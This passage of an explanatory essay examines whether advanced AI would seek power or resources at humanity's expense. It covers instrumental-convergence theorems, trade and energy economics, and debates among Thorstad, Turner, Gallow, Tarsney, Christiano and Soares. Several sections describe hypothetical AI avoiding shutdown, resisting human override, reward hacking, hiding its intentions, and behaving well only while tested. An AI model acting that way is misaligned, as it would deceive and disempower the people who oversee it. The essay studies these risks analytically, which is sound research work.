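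Counting peaceful relationships between species makes the odds look better than they are, because most species need different things and can ignore one another. Cases where a powerful species wanted something that a weaker one was using would be more informative, and supporters of the argument admit that human indifference has been disastrous for many rainforest plants and animals. Some of the friendly examples are also less reassuring than they seem. People have a strong interest in keeping bees alive, but beekeepers also move hives and take honey without giving the bees a choice. Greater capability also makes every option easier, but not necessarily by the same amount.

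People who doubt that AIs would trade with us often say that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, thinks they misunderstand why, since ants could do many things that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing pests away from crops or checking inside walls for smoke. She estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, and guesses that people could hire them for about $5 worth of sugar. A human cleaner costs around $35 an hour. Judging by how quickly meat ants strip a carcass, a colony could carry away about 70 grams of crumbs a day, more than she thinks would fall on the floor of a small cafeteria.

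If people could trade with ants, they could get them to clean their floors, which killing the ants would not achieve. Grace argues that we don't trade with ants because we can't explain an offer to them, and perhaps also because they couldn't remember what they had agreed to. AIs will be able to talk to people, so neither problem would prevent them from trading with us.

Grace is right that the slogan about ants ignores this difference. But being able to communicate doesn't guarantee that the stronger side will trade. Slave owners could talk to the people they enslaved, but still took their labour by force. Grace also points out that ants can do some jobs people can't, whereas AIs may eventually be able to do everything people can, which would leave humans in a worse position to trade than ants.

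Her critics think this difference is decisive. They say hiring ants makes sense only if we can't build something that does the same work with fewer resources. An AI that needed electricity could talk to people and offer to pay them to pedal generators, and they might pedal reliably, but it would have no reason to make the offer because there are much more efficient ways to generate power.

### A wage that doesn't buy lunch

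The law of comparative advantage is economists' standard reason for thinking that people could still trade with an AI that was better than them at everything. Hall illustrates it with a skilled worker and his neighbour Joe. In an hour, the skilled worker can make either eight widgets or four doohickeys, while Joe can make only one widget or one doohickey. The skilled worker is better at both, but he gives up two widgets for each doohickey he makes, while Joe gives up only one.

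Suppose the skilled worker and Joe each work for eight hours. The skilled worker makes 64 widgets, Joe makes 8 doohickeys, and they swap 12 widgets for the 8 doohickeys. The skilled worker ends up with 52 widgets and 8 doohickeys, which would have taken him eight and a half hours to make alone. Joe gets 12 widgets, which would have taken him twelve hours. Both gain, and Hall concludes that AIs and people would also gain from trading, even if the AIs became much more productive.

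The arithmetic is correct, but the example leaves out Joe's food. Suppose that a person needs 1 unit of energy a day to live, counting food and heating, and can do work worth 0.2 a day, while an AI can use the same unit to do work worth 5.

The AI would gain by hiring her at any wage below 0.2, and she would rather have the wage than nothing, so there are gains from trade. But if AIs compete to buy energy, they will bid up to 5 for a unit, because that is what it earns them. Even if she receives the full value of her work, she can buy only

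0.2 ÷ 5 = 0.04 units of energy a day,

or 4 percent of what she needs. She would have to earn 25 times as much as her work is worth just to stay alive. If an AI gave her one of its own units of energy every day in return for her work, it would lose 4.8 on the deal.

Hall's example avoids this problem because nobody else can use Joe's workshop or his food. If the skilled worker could copy himself, as an AI could, he might gain from trading with Joe but gain more from putting a copy in Joe's workshop, where it would make 32 doohickeys a day instead of Joe's 8.

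The wage could be enough to live on if energy were abundant. An AI will use energy on its most valuable opportunities first, so each extra unit may be worth less to it than the one before. If it had so much energy that another unit was worth less than 0.2 to it, the price would fall below 0.2 and the person could live on her wages. Comparative advantage shows that both sides can gain from some trade, but whether a person can live on her gain depends on the price of what she needs.

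### Who gains when AIs buy energy

Defenders of peaceful trade reply that people don't have to live on wages, because they also own land, companies and power stations. Barnett expects people to start out with a lot of capital and to live on it, with help from government welfare, in a kind of comfortable retirement. In the example above, the high energy price that leaves a person without solar panels unable to live would benefit someone who owns them. If her panels produced 2 units of energy a day, she could keep 1 and sell the other for 5, which is 25 times what she could earn from a day's work.

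In a hypothetical village of ten people, each person needs 1 unit of energy a day. One of them owns panels that produce 20 units a day, and the other nine own nothing and each earn $0.20 a day from their work. Before any AIs arrive, the nine can pay the owner at most $1.80 a day between them, and there is plenty of energy for everyone. Then AIs start offering $5 per unit. The owner can now sell his 19 spare units for $95 a day, while the other nine together can afford only 0.36 of the 9 units they need.

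Every sale is voluntary, but nine of the ten villagers can no longer get the energy they need to live. An AI that cared only about its own final goal would have no reason to buy less because of this, unless it expected the villagers or their government to respond.

But the village has become much richer overall and could afford to keep everyone alive. Each of the nine needs another 4.8 a day to buy a unit of energy, or 43.2 in total. A tax of about 45 percent on the owner's sales would raise that much and leave him 51.8 a day, almost 29 times the most he could have earned before the AIs came. This is a real advantage of purchase over theft, because if the AIs had taken the panels without paying, the village would have no proceeds to tax.

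High prices would also encourage people and AIs to produce more energy. If a unit sells for 5, anyone who can generate it for less can make a profit, and as they build more capacity the price should fall. AIs might also make it much cheaper to build solar panels and power stations. In the long run, people without assets could be better off than before. But they need food and heat while this capacity is being built. And if the AIs' demand grew as fast as the supply, the price might not fall.

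People might not keep their assets, either. The owner could sell his panels to an AI instead of selling the power they produce. If he invested the money well, he might stay rich, but if he or his heirs spent it, they would end up in the same position as the other nine. An AI, meanwhile, could save nearly everything it earned and buy more panels. Over time, AIs could lawfully acquire most of the energy supply this way. Defenders can fairly say that a small share of a much richer economy may be worth more than a large share of a poor one. But it matters to the villagers how much energy their share buys, and that amount could fall even as the share grows in money terms.

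Barnett's proposal requires laws that let AIs own property and earn wages, and it also relies on people keeping older legal privileges, including welfare. AIs that owned a large part of the economy would have a financial reason to oppose the taxes that pay for welfare. They could do so through lobbying and campaign spending, where the law allowed it, without taking anything by force.

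## The case that the drive itself has not been shown

Both sides of the dispute over trade assume that an AI would want a great many resources, and they disagree about how it would get them. Thorstad (2026) thinks nobody has established that assumption. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he argues that the leading arguments for danger support a weaker conclusion than they need, though he doesn't try to prove that advanced AI will be safe.

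Thorstad separates the two claims in Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence and adds one about degree:

1. Goal Realization: some things, such as money and power, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
2. Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
3. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

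Goal Pursuit is harder to establish than Goal Realization because an agent usually has more than one goal. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He might occasionally compromise those values, but he wouldn't abandon them for a large gain.

Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is harder still to show. Thorstad notes that most people want some money, but far fewer would seriously harm others to get rich, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. He thinks this is because most people find the idea of ruling the world unappealing, not only because they expect to fail.

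The bank example depends on Thorstad's scruples, which Minsky's machine lacks, so the example doesn't show that an AI with a single goal would hold back. It does show that Thorstad's opponents have to establish that AIs would care so little about people that they would accept disempowering humanity to gain power. Thorstad is also arguing about an extreme outcome, and doubts about it don't rule out shortages like the one in the village where AIs bid up the price of energy.

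### How misaligned an AI would have to be

A common reply is that people will soon deploy misaligned AIs, and that misaligned AIs would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad thinks the second claim depends on how misaligned they are. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but would not endanger anyone. He describes two kinds of misalignment that would be severe enough to lead to catastrophic power-seeking.

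In catastrophic underweighting, the AI treats some forms of human disempowerment as much less bad than it should. In rapid swamping, the AI values something else so strongly that an amount it could realistically get would outweigh the badness of disempowering people.

Suppose an AI could make 1,000 extra units of some product by taking control. A well-aligned AI might value each unit at 1 and count disempowering humanity as a loss of 1,000,000, so it would leave people in charge. An AI could instead take over because of underweighting, where it counts the loss as only 10, or because of swamping, where it keeps the loss at 1,000,000 but values each unit at 5,000 and so gains 5,000,000. Only the ratio of gain to loss matters for this choice, but the two faults could look quite different beforehand. An AI with the swamping fault might weigh people's interests properly in everyday matters and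 fail only when it could make an enormous amount of its product. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, underweighting shrinks the loss Δ, while swamping enlarges the gain from taking the region's resources.

Thorstad considers two ways in which training could produce such an AI. The first is that its makers might reward the wrong thing. One system earned rewards for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that is supposed to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives every living person tumours so that it can test treatments. The second is that a system might learn a goal that works in training but leads it astray elsewhere. An agent that learned to open chests with keys also came to value the keys, and in a setting with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests.

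Thorstad accepts that such failures happen but says that no known case comes close to the required severity, and that many involve very simple systems. Language models understand instructions much better than those systems do. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked if it would consider infecting everyone with tumours. Its answer was no, and it gave moral reasons.

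The exchange is good evidence that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but weak evidence about what a powerful system would do. Thorstad himself observes that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would gain nothing by saying so, so a deceptive system would give the same answer as a scrupulous one. A model can also explain why collecting keys is a mistake without having the goal of opening chests. Still, Russell's story requires a superintelligence to follow its instruction as literally as a much simpler program would, and anyone who expects that should explain why.

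### Counting goals

Thorstad thinks informal arguments like these left many people unconvinced, which led researchers to look for mathematical proofs. Most later work builds on the result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which appeared at a conference in 2021.

Their world is a finite set of states, and the agent's actions move it between states, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function gives each state a number for how much the agent values being there. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the highest total reward. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, so an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient.

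A state gives an agent power if the agent could do well from there under many different reward functions. Turner and colleagues define it as an average:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the highest total reward the agent could earn starting from state s, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s, because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

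Suppose an agent stands in front of two doors. The left door leads to a single end state, A. The right door leads to a room from which the agent can go to one of three other end states, B, C or D. The agent can't go back through a door, and it stays forever in whichever end state it reaches. It is so patient that only the end state matters to it.

If the rewards for the four end states are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, each state is equally likely to be the best, so the best one is behind the right door three times in four. The right-hand room also gives the agent more power, because the largest of three such numbers averages 3/4, while the single number behind the left door averages 1/2.

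Turner and colleagues can also define "most reward functions" without assuming that anyone picks rewards at random. They mean that, whatever rewards we start with, at least as many ways of assigning them to the end states favour the right door as favour the left. For example, the rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. In 6 of these, A gets the 4 and the agent goes left, and in the other 18 it goes right. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote in which the option with fewer choices can never win.

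The vote can be less decisive than it sounds. If the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, there are only four arrangements. The right door is a best choice in all of them, but it is strictly better than the left door only when A gets the 0. In the other three, the left door is just as good. An agent that gets the same high reward from nearly every outcome gains little from having more options.

The general theorem applies when the possibilities behind one choice include a relabelled copy of those behind another, and the agent can't reach them by some other route. Shutdown is like the left door, because an agent that is switched off stays in one state. In Pac-Man, when the ghosts catch a player, the game goes to a single "game over" state, while a living player can still reach thousands of others. Optimal policies therefore tend to avoid the ghosts, even though most reward functions are nothing like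 the game's usual score.

### From keeping options to taking resources

In the example with the doors, the agent does not need to take anything from anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they do not prove it. They say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others, and that their results do not prove that a superintelligence would seek power.

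Thorstad's first objection is that an AI's reluctance to be switched off doesn't show that it would try to disempower humanity. That reluctance would help explain why people couldn't easily stop an AI that was already trying. Power in this sense is just the ability to achieve one's goals, which would also be useful to an agent that wanted to save the whales.

Agents may not take the option with the most power. Turner and colleagues give a small example with two routes. The first can lead to any of three end states and the second to only two of them, but the first is a detour for an agent that wants either of those two. With random rewards, the first route has more power (3/4 against 2/3), yet it is the best choice only one time in three.

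Thorstad also objects that people could manipulate the count. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. An agent can move freely inside it but can never leave. In the example with the doors, we could replace A with five harmless states. The best of the eight end states would then be behind the left door five times in eight, so by the theorem, going left would be optimal more often than going right.

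If Turner and colleagues accept this result, they must also accept that people could make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland. If they answer that a sensible agent would see that the five states are much the same, they can no longer use the number of states to infer what agents prefer. They could perhaps say that states in the outside world differ in more ways that matter to an agent. A world with a new power station differs more from one without it than a world with 40 sheep differs from one with 41. That is plausible, but it is a claim about which goals agents have, and counting states doesn't establish it.

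His last objection is that shuffling an agent's values tells us little about how the agent will behave. Suppose he gives a value of 1 to helping an old woman across the road and −100 to robbing her. If we swapped the numbers, he would rob her, but that doesn't show he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would create many more shuffles that favour crime, without making him more likely to commit a crime. The same may be true of an AI that has learned from reasonably good examples.

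This objection seems the most damaging, because the theorem doesn't account for training. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some shuffles may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, although they think it may be hard to avoid one that encourages harmful power-seeking. But Thorstad's comparison with himself doesn't establish what training produces either, because he grew up among people and shares their evolutionary history, while an AI learns from text and rewards. The two sides disagree about whether that gives an AI similarly firm scruples.

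### Learned behaviour

Real systems also fall short of optimal policies. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy has you buy the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say you have the power to win. They describe two rooms with an enormous number of buttons. In the first, half the buttons open one exit and half open another. The second has three exits, but two of them each open only with one specific button. The second room has more power by the formula because an optimal agent knows which buttons to press. An agent that learned by trial and error would almost never find them, so the first room would give it more real choice.

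Later work partly addresses this. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) describes a 2022 result by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli that covers many decision rules besides optimal ones, although it still counts across shuffled objectives. Clark also describes a 2023 argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar that an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation if it has learned a goal consistent with its training. Their argument is mathematical, not experimental, and assumes that training gives the agent a goal. It brings the theory closer to real training, but it is about shutdown and leaves open how much power an agent would seek.

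### What random desires imply

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that even if an AI's goals were random, it would have only a few weak biases, none of them towards gathering resources.

Like Thorstad, Gallow distinguishes what would be useful from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values his time more and would probably fail. Similarly, a superintelligence that only wanted to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would have no reason to hoard resources first, because that would delay the milk.

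Some people have told Gallow that a superintelligence could get resources at much lower cost. He replies that this assumes something about the AI's desires, because a cost is something an agent doesn't want. But time and energy are costs to any agent with another use for them, and a more capable agent could need less of both to get the same resources. It would also get better at everything else it might do with its time, though, so it isn't obvious that gathering resources would become relatively more attractive.

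In Gallow's model, each complete way the world could turn out has a number for how much the AI likes it. We don't know these numbers, so he treats them as independent random draws with the same average, each as likely to be above the average as below it. Each outcome includes what the AI did to bring it about, so the AI can like or dislike particular methods. In any single choice between two acts, the AI is equally likely to prefer either one, so there is a 50 percent chance that it would rather seize a power station than leave it alone.

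A bias appears when there are at least three acts. Suppose one act has a certain outcome and another is a coin toss between two outcomes. The value of the first is a single random draw, and the value of the second is the average of two draws, which usually lies closer to the middle. In general, the spread of an act's value is proportional to

√(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²),

where the p's are the probabilities of its possible outcomes. This is 1 for the certain outcome and about 0.71 for the coin toss. If the draws come from a bell-shaped distribution, the act with the wider spread is more likely to be the best of the three, and also more likely to be the worst. So the AI is biased towards acts that leave less to chance.

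The bias toward leaving less to chance is modest. In Gallow's example, the AI would choose among three acts with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 percent. In any one-off choice among three acts, each has at least a 25 percent chance of being chosen. Leaving less to chance is also different from gathering resources or surviving. If the AI is a novel and disruptive agent, its survival could make the future less predictable.

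Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's present desires and another towards choices that allow more choices later. Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute the first bias in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. The second bias fits the example with the doors. But, as Thorstad reports, Gallow argues that disempowering people might remove options, since it would leave the AI with fewer agents to interact with.

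But independent draws produce very odd desires. The AI might love a world with 1,000 paperclips, hate one with 1,001 and love one with 1,002. A paperclip maximizer likes each of these worlds a little more than the last, so wire and electricity are useful to it. If AIs tend to have orderly goals like this, more of them will have a use for resources than Gallow's model implies. His result shows that ignorance about an AI's goals isn't enough to support the claim that such AIs would gather resources, but it doesn't refute that claim.

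### When options can't be ranked

Tarsney uses a looser definition of a random goal. Every shuffle of the agent's values is equally likely, no set of values is impossible, and the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes, but the values don't have to be independent. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome.

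On this definition, if one situation offers every lottery that another does and some more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the first situation extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is practically certain to prefer it and would accept a small enough risk to get it. Tarsney thinks extra money, energy or compute might extend the range in this way, which gives some support to the idea that resources are a convergent goal. But in most real choices, each option rules out something the other allows.

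He proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict what random agents will do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and the agent must choose between a shield and a boost. The shield lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The boost lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, giving that outcome a probability of 3/12 and the rest 1/12 each.

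| Agent | Value of the shield | Value of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 11/12 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

The easy-to-please agent chooses the shield and the hard-to-please agent chooses the boost. To predict which a random agent would choose, we need to know which kind is more common.

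The difficulty matters less when one of the options is close to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power could have whatever the shield or the boost offered, so both agents would want it. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. According to Tarsney, the convergence thesis therefore predicts more about AIs with a good chance of getting that far, unless they already expect a very good outcome or seeking power would have serious drawbacks. It may predict little about AIs that live among many others of similar strength, where none can hope to dominate the rest.

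Even then, more power for one agent doesn't have to mean less for another. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are all so timid that they would agree to any toppings one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. If they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, each person's power would limit the others'. An AI that wanted to use the same land as people would be in a similar conflict with them.

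### Systems that may not maximise anything

All these models assume that the agent picks whatever best serves a single measure of value. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that convergence arguments treat an intelligent agent as a unified optimiser with one overriding goal that determines all its instrumental goals. A language model instead selects its answers partly at random from plausible continuations of a conversation, guided by the conversation so far.

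Some defenders of the assumption reply that training would turn any sufficiently capable system into a maximiser, because other agents could exploit it if it weren't one. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny to swap his drink for one he prefers. After three swaps he has the drink he started with and is three pence poorer. Training that penalised such losses would tend to remove circular preferences. Tarsney doubts that this shows every capable agent would behave like a maximiser. One reason for doubt is that a system only has to avoid the exploitative trades it actually encounters, which doesn't require a consistent ranking of every possible state of the world.

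The way a language model produces text doesn't settle the matter either. A chess program that chose at random among its good moves would still be trying to win. Tarsney notes that people can build a language model into a larger system that takes an objective from a user, plans how to achieve it, carries out the plan and adjusts to what happens. Such a system could pursue a goal quite persistently. But the goal may last only as long as the task, and a system that switches from one user's goal to another's has little reason to stockpile resources for the future.

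An agent can also maximise without being dangerous. Tarsney's definition allows any ranking of outcomes, including one that ranks last every outcome in which people lose control. So proving that advanced AIs would be maximisers would still not answer Thorstad's question about their scruples.

### What the replies achieve

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's result about agents indifferent to a region avoids much of the dispute over random goals. It applies to each such agent individually, so it doesn't depend on averaging over goals or counting shuffled versions of them. Neither Dreamland nor Gallow's choice of distribution affects it.

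But indifference is a strong assumption about the agent's goals. It is an extreme case of catastrophic underweighting, a kind of misalignment that Thorstad says somebody has to show training would produce. In Gallow's model with bell-shaped distributions, the chance that an AI is exactly indifferent to what happens to people is zero, because it has some random preference about everything. Indifference is a natural assumption about a machine that only wants to calculate digits of pi, but it is less obviously right for a system that has learned from human writing and earned rewards for treating people well. The result also shows only that the agent takes something, which doesn't address Thorstad's objection about degree.

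Clark replies to Gallow with a similar argument about people's power to override an AI. It concerns an AI that treats its goal as settled, sees no use in being corrected, and has a goal that doesn't depend on the welfare of the people who might intervene. Whatever the goal is, such an AI will expect to achieve less of it if those people might intervene. This argument also requires no distribution over goals. Clark concedes that it establishes an incentive but doesn't predict what an AI will do, because it gives the direction of the effect and not its size. The incentive needn't lead to force, since an AI might comply or try to make itself indispensable. The argument doesn't cover agents with gaps in their preferences, and Clark notes that one proposal for making AIs accept shutdown deliberately creates such gaps.

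Others reply that a weak bias could still matter a great deal in a very capable agent. Tarsney says even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. This fairly answers Gallow's point that the biases are too weak to make catastrophe the default outcome, because a disaster can deserve attention without being the default. If ten AI systems each had an independent 5 percent chance of attempting a takeover, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 40 percent.

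The reply doesn't show, though, that 5 percent is a reasonable figure, or that a bias towards certainty or more options would lead an AI to take things from people. It is strongest if a single agent could come close to absolute power, because Tarsney's results are most predictive in that case. In a world of many evenly matched agents, a weak preference for keeping options open might only lead an AI to build up some extra savings.

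More theorems of this kind probably won't settle the remaining questions, because the answers depend on the goals that training produces. Researchers could give AI systems chances to gain resources in ways that cause some harm to people, and increase the gain until the system accepted the harm. A system that refused small gains but accepted large ones would show signs of swamping, while one that accepted almost any gain would be underweighting the harm. They could also check whether more capable systems pursue the same goals more consistently across unrelated tasks, which would be evidence about whether those systems are becoming maximisers.

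A system that recognised that it was in such an experiment might behave well only until the experiment ended. To rule that out, researchers would need to examine how the system reaches its decisions, and Thorstad acknowledges that even current systems are hard to interpret.

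## How much energy it would want, and what sparing humans would cost

How far an AI would go for resources depends partly on how much it could use. For energy, physics gives rough answers.

Most other resources depend on energy. Chips need electricity to run, factories need it to refine metal and make more chips, and trucks and rockets need fuel. With enough energy, an AI could even extract metal from very poor ore. Using energy also produces heat. A chip that draws 1,000 watts gives off as much heat as a 1,000-watt heater, and that heat has to go somewhere. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency, which advises governments, expects that by 2027 a rack of AI servers, about the size of a large fridge, could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. It compares the heat from a rack to that of 30 gas boilers.

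### From one data centre to the Sun

The largest tracked AI data centre is Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that in November its computing hardware could draw about 1,037 megawatts (MW). By comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. A Microsoft site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

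The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA. That is an average of 55 gigawatts (GW) and about 1.7 percent of world electricity use, which Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026) puts at 28,600 TWh. Much of the data centres' electricity use had nothing to do with AI, but consumption rose 50 percent that year in those that focus on AI, compared with 17 percent across all data centres. The IEA expected the total to reach 950 TWh by 2030. Its later World Energy Outlook raised the figure to 1,000 TWh, as Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports.

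Better efficiency has not reduced this demand. The IEA says that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but people have found more tasks, and some of the new ones use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. A system's total energy use can therefore rise even as each calculation takes much less, though this evidence is about customers and companies and doesn't show that an AI would want more energy for itself.

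Today's data centres are tiny compared with what nature supplies:

| Source or use | Power in watts | Doublings from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Largest AI data centre (capacity) | 1.0 × 10⁹ | |
| All data centres, 2025 average | 5.5 × 10¹⁰ | 5.7 |
| All human energy use | 2 × 10¹³ | 8.5 |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 13.1 |
| The Sun's total output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 31.1 |

The IEA projects that data-centre electricity use will double in about five years. If that pace somehow continued, after 43 years data centres would use as much energy as humanity uses now. After another 65 years their energy use would match the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and after a further 155 years it would match the Sun's whole output. With one doubling a year, the three stages would take about 9, 13 and 31 years. This arithmetic is not a forecast, and a shortage of almost anything could stop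 the growth. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Part of that gain comes from chips that do more computing per watt, so energy use has grown more slowly.

Power use would have to double 53 times to go from the level of today's data centres to the Sun's full output, and 31 of those doublings come after an AI would already be using as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Almost all the energy an AI could want is therefore beyond Earth. But it would have to start on Earth, where people are using the same supply.

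### The heat limit

An AI that stayed on the Earth would run into trouble with heat long before it ran out of fuel. The Earth reflects about 30 percent of the sunlight that reaches it and absorbs the rest, about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. To keep a steady temperature, it must radiate the same amount back into space. The power that a warm body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature T, measured in kelvins:

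P ∝ T⁴

Seen from space, the Earth radiates like a body at about 255 K, or −18 °C. (The ground is warmer because the atmosphere traps heat.) Suppose machines released extra heat equal to 1 percent of the absorbed sunlight. The new radiating temperature would be

255 × 1.01^(1/4) ≈ 255.6 K,

a rise of about 0.6 K. Feedbacks would probably make the warming at the surface larger, for example because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat.

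One percent of absorbed sunlight is 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, about 60 times what humanity uses now, so an AI economy could reach that level with six doublings of today's total. The heat from present human energy use warms the Earth by only about 0.01 K, far less than greenhouse gases do. Releasing heat equal to 10 percent of absorbed sunlight would warm it by about 6 K, before feedbacks. If machines on the ground released as much heat as all the sunlight reaching the Earth, the rise would be about 60 K, and no one could live here.

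The calculation covers energy that would not otherwise have warmed the Earth, such as energy from fusion, uranium or coal, or beamed down from space. Solar panels on the ground are different, because most of the light they catch would have become heat anyway, but they need land. Generating 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts would take about a third of the world's land, given the average sunlight that Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume and panels that turn a fifth of it into electricity.

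So people would suffer from an AI's growth on Earth even if it never touched their power stations. The heat might barely affect the AI, since chips can run at temperatures that would kill a person. It might still prefer to put its computers in space for other reasons. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that cooling them may be easier there, and that panels in the asteroid belt may collect sunlight more easily.

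### Why a large Sun does not protect the Earth

Tipler argues from this abundance that a powerful AI would leave people alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares respond with rough figures for the energy available on Earth: a square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and the living things on it hold about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy. They find it hard to believe that collecting this energy would take an AI more resources than it yielded, since people already profit from farming and forestry.

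Their figures also show that an AI's incentive to use living things as fuel would shrink as it gained access to more energy. The living things on a square metre of land contain about as much energy as the sunlight that falls on it in ten days. Across all the Earth's land, they hold about 1.5 × 10²² joules, enough to power human civilization at its present rate for 24 years. That is valuable fuel to an AI confined to the Earth, but an AI that had surrounded the Sun with collectors would receive the same amount every 40 microseconds. The reply still works for an AI that cares nothing about people, because 40 microseconds of sunlight is more than zero, but it is much less convincing for an AI that has even a slight reason to spare them.

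Yudkowsky's essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* is about the sunlight. He imagines a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors around the whole Sun, and asks what it would cost to leave a hole in it for the Earth. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc of radius R at a distance d, so its share of the light is

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² = (6.4 × 10⁶ / 3 × 10¹¹)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

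or about one part in 2.2 billion. His comparison with Bernard Arnault's $77 comes from multiplying this fraction by Arnault's fortune.

Even without the hole, the Earth might not freeze. A shell inside the Earth's orbit would have to radiate away the energy it used, and if it did so evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive about as much power as before. But that power would arrive as infrared, which plants can't use, so crops would fail even if the Earth stayed more or less warm.

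A very patient AI might not want the Sun to shine at all, because it might see sunlight as wasted energy. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and that computers need mass and energy. The essay also mentions reversible computing, a way of calculating that in principle wastes very little energy, so an AI would not have to use its store quickly. If the AI put the Sun out to save the fuel, it would have to light the Earth some other way to keep people alive. Doing that for five billion years would take roughly three parts in 100 billion of the energy that fusing the Sun's hydrogen could release, so if the AI wanted to keep people alive this way, it would also take little of its energy.

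As in the Bit Universe, abundance reduces how much an AI has to care about people to spare them, though it can't make the AI care at all. Being willing to give up a billionth of its energy for people would be enough for the AI to keep the hole open, but the same willingness would do almost nothing to protect them if the Earth were half of everything the AI had.

### What a very slight regard for people could buy

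Paul Christiano, who researches how to get AI systems to do what people intend, guessed in an exchange with Soares that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. He thought keeping the Earth livable might delay the AI's expansion by about a month, and that the energy in the biosphere was negligible even compared with that delay. With so little to gain, even a tiny preference about whether people survived would matter more to the AI than the resources.

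Christiano estimates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on protecting the environment, and even on showing respect to gods they are fairly sure do not exist. Humans are the only highly intelligent species we can examine, and he thinks they devote more than a millionth of their resources to what weaker creatures want. AI systems learn by imitating people, and they do well in training when they seem kind, so he sees no good reason to be confident that an AI would end up a million times less kind than we are. Messier preferences would also make it more likely that at least one of them favours people.

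One counter-argument did persuade him. Evolution shaped human kindness before our ancestors were very clever, but companies keep training AIs as they become more capable, so kindness would eventually disappear if it were a serious handicap in that training. Whether it is depends on the tasks. Caring about people is probably only a small handicap for an AI rewarded for helping them, but it might be a large one if the rewards come from winning ruthless contests.

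Soares agreed that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying living people's preferences in exactly the right way, they might well have a good future. He doubted that an AI would do it in the right way, partly for reasons that he and Yudkowsky later gave in their book's supplement. He also argued that an AI might not satisfy those preferences even if doing so took few resources, because it might prefer to use the same resources for something else. He might pay $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could instead help them grow into creatures that understood friendship. An AI with a faint interest in people could likewise use its trillionth to replace us with something it preferred.

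This is a good objection to the idea that an AI would spare humans because doing so would take few resources, but its strength depends on what the AI cares about. A collector who likes old chairs will swap one for a better one, but most people wouldn't swap their dog for a better dog. Soares also said that his argument about atoms and sunlight applied only to an AI that doesn't care about people at all. Christiano accepts that such an AI might kill everyone for the resources, but considers this one of the less likely ways for people to die. So they disagree less about how many resources sparing people would take than about whether the AI would have any motive to give them up.

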